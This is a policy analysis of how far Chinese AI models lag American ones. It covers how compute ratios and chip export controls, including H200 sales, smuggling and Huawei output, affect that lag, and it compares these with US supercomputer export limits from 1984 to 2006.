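Epoch AI found that Chinese models, whether open or closed, have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The lag was longest at the start, because no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024. The average is longer than the one for open models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. This is because the analysis of Chinese models used a stricter rule, which treated models as equal only if they were within one point of each other. American companies such as Meta also published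 strong open models in the early years, which shortened the lag of open models but not that of Chinese models.

### Tests by governments

CAISI's main advantage over a public leaderboard is that it runs the models itself and keeps some of its tests private. It ran V4-Pro on nine tests in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and gave each field equal weight. It then put models and tasks on one scale of ability and difficulty, much as Ho and colleagues did. On CAISI's scale, each extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4-Pro scored about 800, and GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. On a task V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

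CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) put that model, released in June, level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. On cybersecurity alone, GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months.

AISI found much the same for cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the same month. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which is five months older. AISI also let the models attack a simulated company network, in 32 steps that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older.

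AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, because V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models even at its release. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations, and they lack the defenders and alarms of a well-protected company.

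Later measurements give no clear trend. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, beat GLM-5.2 at writing exploits but trailed the best American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI warned that this estimate was less certain than its others because it came from a single test of 41 tasks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on cybersecurity. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could fall nine months behind. To judge whether its policy is working, a government would have to follow one measure over time, because switching between measures could produce a trend in either direction.

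### What the scores leave out

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned Kimi K3 to popular tests, because the model had exceptionally strong scores but seemed brittle. PortBench, a private CAISI test that asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, shows how much such tuning could matter. GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, but the two were within about two points of each other on three public sets of competition mathematics problems. The mathematics scores are near the maximum, so they would have been close anyway, but PortBench still suggests a much larger gap than the public tests do.

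*How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of public and private tests, concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If Epoch's four-month estimate were too low by the same factor, the lag would be close to CAISI's eight months. The same analysis mentions that testers often use outside companies to run Chinese models, and that some of these companies may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is. CAISI ruled this out by downloading the weights, running the models on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published results.

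Chinese developers may be no more prone than American ones to overstate their scores. An unsigned project page by SPAR (2026), a research programme, compares 194 scores that developers reported with independent results for the same models. The developers' figures were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between the two countries. If both sides exaggerate equally, the comparison may still be fair. CAISI's finding about V4-Pro is a separate problem, because the choice of tests can favour a model even when its reported scores are honest.

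Unreleased models are another gap in the data. Epoch's index includes only models with enough public scores, and American companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, with its protective filters off. It earned 57% of the available points on the exploit-writing test, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. Chinese companies could be holding models back too, and outsiders know even less about those.

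A lag also doesn't measure how much the frontier gained in the meantime. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2's four-month lag on the short tasks means that it matched the models from just before the jump, and AISI cautions that this doesn't predict how soon open models will make the same jump.

Leaderboard percentages are even harder to interpret. According to The Business Times, the 3% gap that Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October came from LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. DeepSeek's model also lost 14% more points than Anthropic's (18.9 against 16.6). Neither percentage gives the lag in months. Epoch's estimate of a 6 to 7 month lag on cybersecurity came out 11 days later.

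### Measuring compute instead

Training compute is harder to fake than a test score, but it doesn't measure how capable the resulting model is. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though it labels this figure speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than seven months later, scored slightly higher on Epoch's index but was trained with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 86 times less.

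A country's share of installed chips matters for everything it might do with AI, including running models for users. But estimates of the American advantage over China range from about 3:1 to 16:1. The CSIS estimate for the end of 2025 is the lowest because it counts chips without adjusting for speed. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives shares of 77% for the United States and 12% for China, or 6.4:1, though it also refers to "roughly 10 times". Parrack estimates 9:1, and 80,000 Hours estimates 16:1. The ratio also depends on whether a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is counted as China's, Malaysia's or that of its owner's country.

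### From a compute ratio to a lag

A simple formula connects the two kinds of measurement. Let r be the leader's compute divided by the rival's. Let a be the factor by which the leader's compute grows each year, and g the yearly gain from better methods. L years ago, the leader had a^L times less compute than it has now, and its methods were g^L times less efficient. Its effective compute was therefore smaller by a factor of (a × g)^L. If the rival has the latest methods, its effective compute is smaller than the leader's by a factor of r. The rival is where the leader was L years ago when

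(a × g)^L = r

and taking logarithms gives

L = ln(r) / ln(a × g)

For a tenfold ratio, with a = 5 and g = 3, the lag is 2.30 / 2.71 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months. An a of 5 may be a little high, because Epoch's estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 imply that the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between those two models. That rate would make the lag 11 months.

The table gives the predicted lag in months for the different estimates of the American advantage, with a = 5.

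| Leader's compute advantage | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (CSIS, number of chips) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 6.4 (RAND, shares) | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 9 (Parrack) | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 16 (80,000 Hours) | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

With r = 16 and g = 3, the formula gives almost the same answer as the Institute for Progress, which estimated 13 months for a 16-fold advantage.

Most measured lags are between four and eight months, shorter than the formula predicts at g = 3 unless the American advantage is small. This is probably because g = 3 is too low for a follower. CAISI judged that DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched GPT-5. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used 6.8 times less compute, eight and a half months later, which implies an efficiency gain of about 15-fold a year. That is close to MIRI's median of 16, and at that rate a ninefold advantage should produce a lag of about six months.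 Part of the gain probably comes from distillation.

This is only one pair of models, though, and Epoch calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative. The same calculation for Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 gives a gain of about 3,000-fold a year, mainly because xAI trained Grok 4 so inefficiently.

Some of the difference may come from the measured lags, which would be longer if testers corrected for training aimed at public tests and could include unreleased models. Some may also come from r, because the formula needs the ratio of compute behind the two sides' best models, but analysts usually use the ratio of two countries' compute.

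The formula can also give too short a lag, because it assumes that the rival has the latest methods. Suppose the leader keeps its methods secret, and the rival's methods are exactly as old as its lag. Then g drops out, leaving

L = ln(r) / ln(a)

which is 17 months for a tenfold ratio at a = 5. The measured lags are far shorter, so Chinese developers are probably not waiting that long for new methods, either because they learn American ones quickly or because they invent their own.

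The formula's inputs are too uncertain to predict next year's lag to the month, but it is more useful for estimating the effect of a policy change. Doubling the compute ratio adds ln 2 / ln(a × g) years to the lag, whatever the ratio was before. With a = 5, that is about three months if g = 3 and two months if g = 16.

### One flagship model or a whole industry

Lennart Heim, a co-author of the paper on the access and performance effects, argues that analysts put too much weight on the best model. In the RAND commentary, he compares compute to factory equipment. A company with fewer production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many of them, try out as many new ones, or make them as cheaply. A country short of chips can likewise gather enough for one important training run. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their leading models.

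A country with much less compute than its rival can still match the rival's largest training runs. Suppose the United States has 77 units of compute and China has 12, as in Heim's estimate, and that companies divide them in the following invented shares. One Chinese company has a third of China's compute and uses all of it for one training run, which takes 4 units. Five American companies share their country's compute equally, and each uses a quarter of its own for its largest run, which takes just under 4 units. The best Chinese and American models are then trained with about the same compute, but China has 8 units left for all its other research and for running models, while the United States has about 58.

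In Heim's view, export controls can therefore be working even when the lag is short, because they leave China with fewer companies at the frontier, fewer models in training at once and less capacity to serve users. Allen's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes two Chinese executives on the shortage. Wang Qi of Tencent said in May 2025 that tighter controls would widen the gap with the United States in adopting AI, at least in the short term, as Heim would expect. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same results, a penalty that also applies to flagship models.

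Heim also expected China to match American models in 2025, but on Epoch's index it didn't. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 both came out that December, and they scored 146 and 154. The controls may therefore hold back China's best models more than his argument implies, although other things could also explain the gap. He did expect the controls to matter more as training runs grew. He estimated that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to replace 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and linking that many chips takes more power and harder engineering.

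The gap between 58 units and 8 may reassure a government worried about economic or military rivalry, but not one worried about pathogens, because a single flagship model could be enough to create that danger.

### Reach of deployment

How widely a country's models are used is easy to confuse with how good they are. China looks weak by some measures of use. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, and ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week.

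But many users of Chinese models pay nothing to any Chinese company. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy, though much of that use was hard to track. It attributed this to low cost, the freedom to adapt the models and performance close to the frontier. A model can spread because it is cheap and good enough, so its popularity is weak evidence of whether the lag is three months or nine.

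Qian argues that people who want to show China is winning often switch to other measures of this kind when the benchmarks show it behind, and that most of these measures are not critical to progress at the frontier. Wide use may still matter for other reasons, such as how much American companies come to depend on Chinese developers, but it is not a good measure of Chinese computing power. When an American company downloads an Alibaba model and runs it in Virginia, China's models gain a user, but the chips running the model are in the United States.

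## Keeping a rival behind through the flow of new chips

A lead in compute shrinks unless the leader keeps renewing it, because the chips a country owns today soon become a small part of the total. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a country's stock of chips grows at the same rate, the chips it had two years ago make up 16% of its current stock, and those it had three years ago about 6%.

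Suppose the leader has ten units of computing power, the rival has one, and the government lifts its controls. Over the next year the leader buys 15 more units, bringing its stock to 25. If the rival also buys 15, it ends the year with 16, and the leader's advantage falls from tenfold to about 1.6-fold. Chinese developers would probably have the money to buy on that scale. *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, quotes DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng as saying that money "has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the chip bans.

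By the same arithmetic, a control can widen the gap without the government taking back any chips, as long as the rival's stock grows more slowly than the leader's.

### Three years from a tenfold lead

In the previous section's example, the leader has ten times the rival's compute, the compute in the leader's largest training runs grows fivefold a year, and better methods make everyone's compute three times as effective each year. If the rival's compute also grows fivefold a year, the leader keeps its tenfold advantage and the rival stays about 10 months behind.

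Now suppose that a control holds the rival's growth to 1.5-fold a year.

| Years from now | Leader's compute | Rival's compute | Ratio | Lag | Rival's effective compute (leader's today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 months | 0.1 |
| 1 | 50 | 1.5 | 33 | 16 months | 0.45 |
| 2 | 250 | 2.25 | 111 | 21 months | 2 |
| 3 | 1,250 | 3.4 | 370 | 26 months | 9 |

After three years the ratio is 370 and the lag is 2.2 years, so a government that wanted to keep its rival behind has done very well. But the last column passes 1 during the second year. The rival's effective compute grows 1.5 × 3 = 4.5-fold a year, so it reaches the leader's present level after

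ln 10 / ln 4.5 ≈ 1.5 years

or about 18 months. Without the control it would have taken 10 months. If the leader's best model today can already help someone build a biological weapon, the control has bought eight months, and by the end of the third year the rival has nine times the compute it needs for such a model. Even a perfect embargo, with no new chips at all, would only have kept the rival from that level for 25 months.

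The leader's spending affects the lag, but not when the rival reaches today's level. If the leader's compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, the ratio after three years would be 46 instead of 370, and the lag would grow by nine months instead of 16. A frontier-relative control on chips therefore works partly because it leaves the leader free to invest.

Faster algorithmic progress makes both results worse for the leader. With a yearly gain of 16 instead of 3, the lag goes from 6 months to 16, and the rival reaches the leader's present level in about nine months.

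### What China makes

Whether China's supply is growing at anything like 1.5-fold a year depends first on Huawei, its main maker of AI chips. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* tested this on the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei would still produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025. That figure would fall to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, the same percentages Anthropic has cited, because Nvidia is selling more chips and each new one is much faster. Feith, in a piece published by the Hudson Institute, cites a lower Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce 1% to 2% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026.

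High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit for now. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will be below 4% of Nvidia's, even counting stockpiled foreign memory, smuggled memory and slower substitutes. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In November 2026, no Chinese company could make this memory in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), though CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, had reportedly started trial production of one type. Huawei designs its own high-bandwidth memory but won't disclose who manufactures it.

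Rising prices support the idea of a real shortage. Huawei's older Ascend 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 110,000 by September, and other Chinese chipmakers raised prices by similar proportions. *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian outlet CNews citing Reuters, attributes the increases to the cost of memory, some of which Chinese companies buy on a grey market.

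Limits on chipmaking tools act more slowly. Manufacturers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to print the smallest features on a chip, and China can't buy them. Allen recounts that SMIC, China's leading manufacturer of processors, reportedly ordered one in April 2018, but export controls then blocked the sale. SMIC has been stuck at the 7-nanometre generation for years, so it fits less computing power on each chip than its foreign competitors do. China can partly make up for this by connecting larger numbers of worse chips, as Huawei does, but so far this hasn't produced a large total amount of computing power. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

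### What China buys

Before 2026, the main AI chip that Chinese companies imported legally was Nvidia's H20. They imported almost $18 billion worth between its introduction in 2024 and the American ban of April 2025. Together, those chips could do about as many operations per second as 220,000 H100s. At roughly $80,000 per H100's worth of speed, the H20 was expensive, but its fast memory makes it better at running models than its speed suggests. The United States lifted the ban in July 2025, and China then imposed its own restrictions on importing the chip.

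The H200 followed a similar course. By July 2026 Washington had widened the group of licensed buyers, but Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries as negligible. ByteDance and Tencent received the first shipments in August. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. It stopped these sales in November.

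Many more may be just outside the mainland. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, and that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. Two anonymous people gave the 600,000 figure, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Even at $20,000 each, the chips would be worth $12 billion, five times the Chinese data-centre revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter, and that revenue had been near zero shortly before. Nvidia may not have counted all the chips as sales to China, or the figure may be wrong.

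Chinese officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training, and wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese chips. If this is roughly right, Beijing has restricted H200s more tightly than Washington has.

A slower chip could matter more. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered over three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card slow enough to comply with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. If each card did a fifth of the work of an H100, a ratio invented for illustration, the order would equal over 600,000 H100s. Linking many slow cards for a single large training run is difficult, but the cards could run a great many copies of a finished model.

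### What China smuggles and rents

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number in two ways. The first starts with how chips leave legal channels. Indictments and press investigations describe about 280,000 H100-equivalents that went missing or went to China by the end of 2025. For example, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, and Bloomberg's reporting implies that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. *Diversion and resale* discounts these cases because courts haven't ruled on most of them, then scales them up, assuming that outsiders detect about a quarter of all diversion.

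The other estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one probably sells. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 480,000 of these arrived in 2025.

The result depends heavily on the detection rate, which is close to a guess. But independent customs data suggest that the amounts are large. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. *Diversion and resale* also weakens one common defence of the controls. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) argues that black-market chips come in small, irregular batches that are no use for big training runs. That description fits many dealers in 2024, but not an alleged $2.5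 billion scheme that later moved to Nvidia's newest chips.

Renting is even harder to trace. By March 2026 ByteDance was working with a cloud company in Malaysia on a project with about 36,000 B200s, or about 90,000 H100-equivalents. That is over a hundred times the threshold above which a foreign data centre has needed a licence since November. The Internet Governance Project cites the project as a predictable response to the controls. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about nine million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent commercially. That is the most the whole world could have rented, and China's share must be much smaller.

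The table collects the flows in H100-equivalents.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Made by Huawei | Up to 5% of Nvidia's output (CFR's generous case) | About 390,000 |
| Legal imports | H20s, until April; about 220,000 from 2024 to the ban | Perhaps 80,000 H200s sold in the autumn; up to 600,000 in Hong Kong |
| Smuggled | 480,000 (190,000 to 1.3 million) | No estimate |
| Rented abroad | No reliable total | 90,000 in one ByteDance project |

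The 390,000 figure for Huawei, reported in *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, is an average of several estimates by the think tank CNAS. Other Chinese chipmakers would add to it.

The *Diversion and resale* figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025, or 1.9 million with smuggled chips. If smuggling in 2026 continued at the 2025 rate, Huawei made 390,000 and about 100,000 H200s got through, China would add a little under a million and end the year with 2.8 million. That is growth of roughly 1.5-fold, the same as in the three-year example, though the match is partly luck. China's total excludes rented chips and RTX cards. ChinaTalk's count, which includes Western cloud capacity, came to about 2.7 million, and a second analyst there got 2.8 million by estimating how much compute China's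 AI companies need. The second analyst warns in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

### If China used the whole 50% allowance

The January 2026 rule limits a chip's sales to China and Macau to half of what American customers have bought. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, describes the limit as a share of total TPP, so it effectively counts computing power. CNAS (2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s altogether, with 85% going to American customers, which gives

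0.5 × 0.85 × 2,000,000 = 850,000

CNAS's total for H200s and AMD's MI325X chips for China is equivalent to nearly 900,000 H200s. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates about 890,000. Under a looser reading, in which the government licenses every chip that the rule newly makes eligible, CNAS got 2.3 million. An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100, so all these figures are close to H100-equivalents.

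The next table shows estimates of how such sales would have changed the ratio of American to Chinese compute. By Epoch AI's figures, the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The United States has 72% of all AI compute installed since 2022. If it had the same share of the 2025 stock, it had about 16 million, or 8.5 times as much as China. If the American stock then grew 2.5-fold in 2026, it would have reached 40 million.

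| China's new supply in 2026 | China's stock at the end of 2026 | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips only | 2.3 million | 18 to 1 |
| Also smuggling at the 2025 rate | 2.7 million | 15 to 1 |
| Also the full allowance of 900,000 | 3.6 million | 11 to 1 |
| The same, but with 2.3 million imports | 5 million | 8 to 1 |

Full use of the cap would have made China's stock a third larger. The American lead would still have grown during the year, but more slowly. By the lag formula, with the growth rates of the three-year example, a fall in the ratio of American to Chinese stock from 15 to 11 shortens China's lag by a little over one month. The extra chips would also have let China reach any fixed capability about two months earlier.

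That may understate the effect on Chinese developers, because companies don't spread chips evenly. CSIS estimated that the largest American training runs at the end of 2025 used roughly 100,000 chips, so the allowance would have supplied nearly nine clusters of that size. China's best developer might not have gained much, but several others could have started training frontier models.

The allowance is also close to a one-off, because American purchases of H200s had largely levelled off, according to CNAS. If the world total grew 2.5-fold a year, the 900,000 chips' share of it in 2029 would be about a sixteenth of what it was when they arrived.

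### Do sales pay for the leader's research?

One serious argument for selling chips to China is that it preserves the American lead. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* argues that because chipmaking has huge fixed costs, revenue from China pays for research that keeps American companies ahead. It also argues that American sales keep Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers from building up scale at home. Jensen Huang, while he ran Nvidia, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

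The revenue step is weak while demand exceeds supply. After the November rule on remote access, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that Nvidia might lose $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue the next year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that it would lose none, because other customers were already waiting for its newest chips. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports both claims. Kress had a reason to reassure investors, but if she is right, Nvidia can sell chips withheld from China to other customers at about the same price, and the revenue will fund the same research.

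Sales to China can even reduce the leader's supply of chips. The H200 and the faster B200 use the same kind of high-bandwidth memory. The Institute for Progress (IFP) calculates that if factories can't make more of this memory, producing 100,000 H200s for China delays about 75,000 B200s, which together have 1.7 times the processing power of those H200s. At that rate, building 850,000 new H200s would delay about 640,000 B200s for American customers. Fewer would have been delayed at first, because Nvidia reportedly already had around 700,000 H200s in stock. The January rule requires exporters to certify that their sales won't cause such delays, so the requirement would have either blocked most of the sales or had little effect.

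The Internet Governance Project, which opposes the controls, cites a Federal Reserve study that found export controls since 2010 had cost the affected American companies $158 billion in market value and reduced their revenue by 8.9% on average. These losses may hurt smaller suppliers badly. But the figures cover many products and years, and most of those products weren't sold out. FDD put Nvidia's value alone at about $4 trillion in September 2025, after almost three years of the chip controls.

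If a glut of AI chips ever replaces the shortage, the revenue argument becomes much stronger, because sellers could no longer make up for a lost sale by selling to another buyer.

### Do sales slow Chinese chipmakers?

The other half of ITIF's case depends on Huawei being short of customers, but in 2026 its shortage was of memory. Huawei has no plans to export AI chips on a large scale because it can't meet demand at home, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. While Huawei can sell everything it makes, an H200 that arrives in China adds to Huawei's chips instead of replacing them. The full H200 allowance is also more than twice Huawei's estimated 2026 output, so even if H200s had immediately driven Huawei out of business, China would still have had about 500,000 more H100-equivalents that year than without the H200s.

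Allen rejects the argument's assumption that China's effort to make its own chips depends mainly on American policy. The United States put no export controls on the equipment for making solar cells, and Tesla helped to build up China's suppliers of electric-car parts, yet Chinese companies now dominate solar and are formidable in cars. If the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines, he argues, Beijing would buy them, take them apart and keep funding its own, and nobody would expect the sales to hold back the Chinese submarine industry. He admits the comparison is extreme. A chip is also harder to copy from the finished product than he implies, since most of the difficulty is in the manufacturing. But China started its national chip fund in 2014, long before the AI chip controls.

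Export controls clearly set back at least one Chinese company, Huawei. In 2019, Huawei released a 7-nanometre AI chip made in Taiwan, a year before Nvidia sold one. In 2020, the first Trump administration's controls cut Huawei off from its Taiwanese manufacturer. Allen lists Nvidia among the main beneficiaries, which counts against the claim that controls always help Chinese competitors.

On the other side, American pressure has clearly made China try harder. Allen himself reports that in 2019 the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to remove American technology from its factories, before any significant controls applied to it. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, according to a CSIS estimate cited by the Internet Governance Project. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about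 $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Some of that revenue probably comes from higher prices under the controls, and Huawei can spend it on research.

So the controls may well strengthen Chinese chipmakers' finances, but it isn't clear that selling H200s would weaken the chipmakers much while Beijing rejects most of the chips. The dependence on Nvidia that sellers hope to create has persisted without the sales. Inc. Russia reported in September that leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still trained their models on Nvidia chips.

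The best remaining argument for selling is that chips sold now will soon make up a small share of total compute. Somebody who mainly cares about the ratio of compute in 2030 should worry far less about 900,000 H200s sold in 2026 than about how many chips Chinese factories can make by 2030. If sales reduced that output by even a modest percentage, they could justify giving up those chips. Selling makes sense for somebody who, like Brookings, doesn't expect superintelligence soon, provided the sales do slow Huawei down.

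### Which sales would erode the lead fastest

CFR warns that H200 exports could significantly erode American advantages. The figures above support that warning, but the effect is easy to exaggerate, since even the full allowance would have left an advantage of about 11 to 1. Uncapped sales of current chips would erode the advantage more. IFP estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all exports and nobody smuggled any chips. Approving the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia hoped to sell in China, would have greatly reduced that advantage.

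ITIF proposes replacing the shifting limits with a fixed wait of 6 or 12 months before Chinese companies could order a new chip, plus a ban on sales to military suppliers. This is an almost purely frontier-relative control, but it would produce a lag shorter than the wait itself. Suppose China bought exactly what the United States had bought a year earlier, and stocks and training runs both grew 2.5-fold a year. The American advantage in compute would settle at 2.5 to 1. If methods improved threefold a year and spread freely, China would lag by about five and a half months, because it would be using last year's quantity of chips with this year's methods. With a six-month wait, the lag would be less than three months. The proposal also would not stop China from buying more than the United States had.

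McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, ranks controls on chipmaking equipment above all of these. He calls the equipment the most decisive point of leverage the United States has, because nobody can make advanced chips without American and allied tools, and China finds them unusually hard to copy. The three-year example suggests another reason. A chipmaking machine adds new chips to a rival's stock every year it runs, while a chip adds to the stock once and its contribution then fades, so selling the machine raises the rival's growth rate.

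The equipment controls also let the most through legally. McGuire told Congress that the Netherlands and Japan had not fully matched the American restrictions, so advanced Chinese factories could still get allied tools, parts and servicing. China's imports of chipmaking equipment have reached a record $51.1 billion a year, with most of the growth coming from Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore. The American share has fallen from 23% to 9% in ten years. Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of tools, partly to use in its factories and partly to take apart and copy, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

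## Choosing and revising the numbers in a rule

Most compute controls depend on a number, such as 12 million TPP or 10^26 FLOP, and officials have to choose that number and decide when to change it. American officials had the same problem with supercomputers in the 1990s. The government kept the machines from the Soviet bloc, and later from countries such as China, because they were useful for designing nuclear weapons, breaking codes and finding submarines.

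### Supercomputers, 1984 to 2006

In 1984 the United States and Japan, which made the fastest computers, agreed to coordinate their exports. For seven years the two governments worked from a list of the ten or so fastest machines, according to *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study of the controls (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). US officials also added new machines that passed 100 million operations a second. The governments didn't publish the terms, and manufacturers thought the decisions were arbitrary. In June 1991 the two countries replaced the list with a limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops).

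Ordinary hardware overtook that limit within two years. When President Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked him to raise it because her company was building desktop workstations that counted as supercomputers. The government raised the limit repeatedly over the next nine years.

| Date | Limit in Mtops | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
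| February 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | Most exports |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Exports to countries like Russia and China |
| January 2002 | 190,000, up from 85,000 | Exports to countries like Russia and China |

The rows describe slightly different rules, but the last two cover the same group of countries, whose limit rose almost sevenfold in 17 months. IT World Canada reported that the Bush administration made the last increase because it expected computers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors to flood the market in early 2002, and concluded that other countries would sell such machines if the United States didn't.

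The government also tried setting different limits for different buyers. GAO (2000), the auditing agency of Congress, describes a group of 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, where sales to military buyers required a licence at a lower computer speed than sales to civilian buyers. Exporters had to work out whether a buyer was military or civilian, which GAO noted was especially hard in China.

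Congress grew suspicious of the increases. In 1997 it wrote the 2,000 Mtops level into law, while allowing for a different one, and by 1999 it required the executive branch to submit a report justifying proposed changes. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the executive branch had not clearly explained which security interests it was protecting at each level of performance. In 2002 GAO asked for more thorough analysis, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the executive branch's latest report still did not fully meet the law's requirements.

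### When a limit is still useful

Goodman and colleagues proposed a test for whether a limit was worth having at all. They thought the policy rested on three premises:

- Some problems of great importance to national security need a high-performance computer, or go badly without one.
- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military skill to work on those problems.
- The computers have features that let governments control them.

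The most useful part of the test is the range it gives for the number itself. Let U be the performance of the most powerful computer that anyone can get without effective control, and let M be the least performance that some dangerous application needs. A useful limit has to satisfy

U ≤ limit < M

A limit below U covers sales that the government can't stop, while a limit above every M lets buyers get all the performance they need for dangerous work without a licence. Once U passes M for every application, no limit avoids both problems, and the control no longer serves its purpose.

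Goodman and colleagues estimated U from facts such as how many units manufacturers made, how small the machines were and how many dealers sold them. They put it at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and more than 16,000 before 2000. They found M by asking engineers for the smallest computer that would do each job. One group of applications started at about 7,000 Mtops. Another, which included detailed weather forecasts for military operations and defence against anti-ship missiles, started at 10,000. A limit of 7,000 would therefore have worked in 1995 but become obsolete within about two years.

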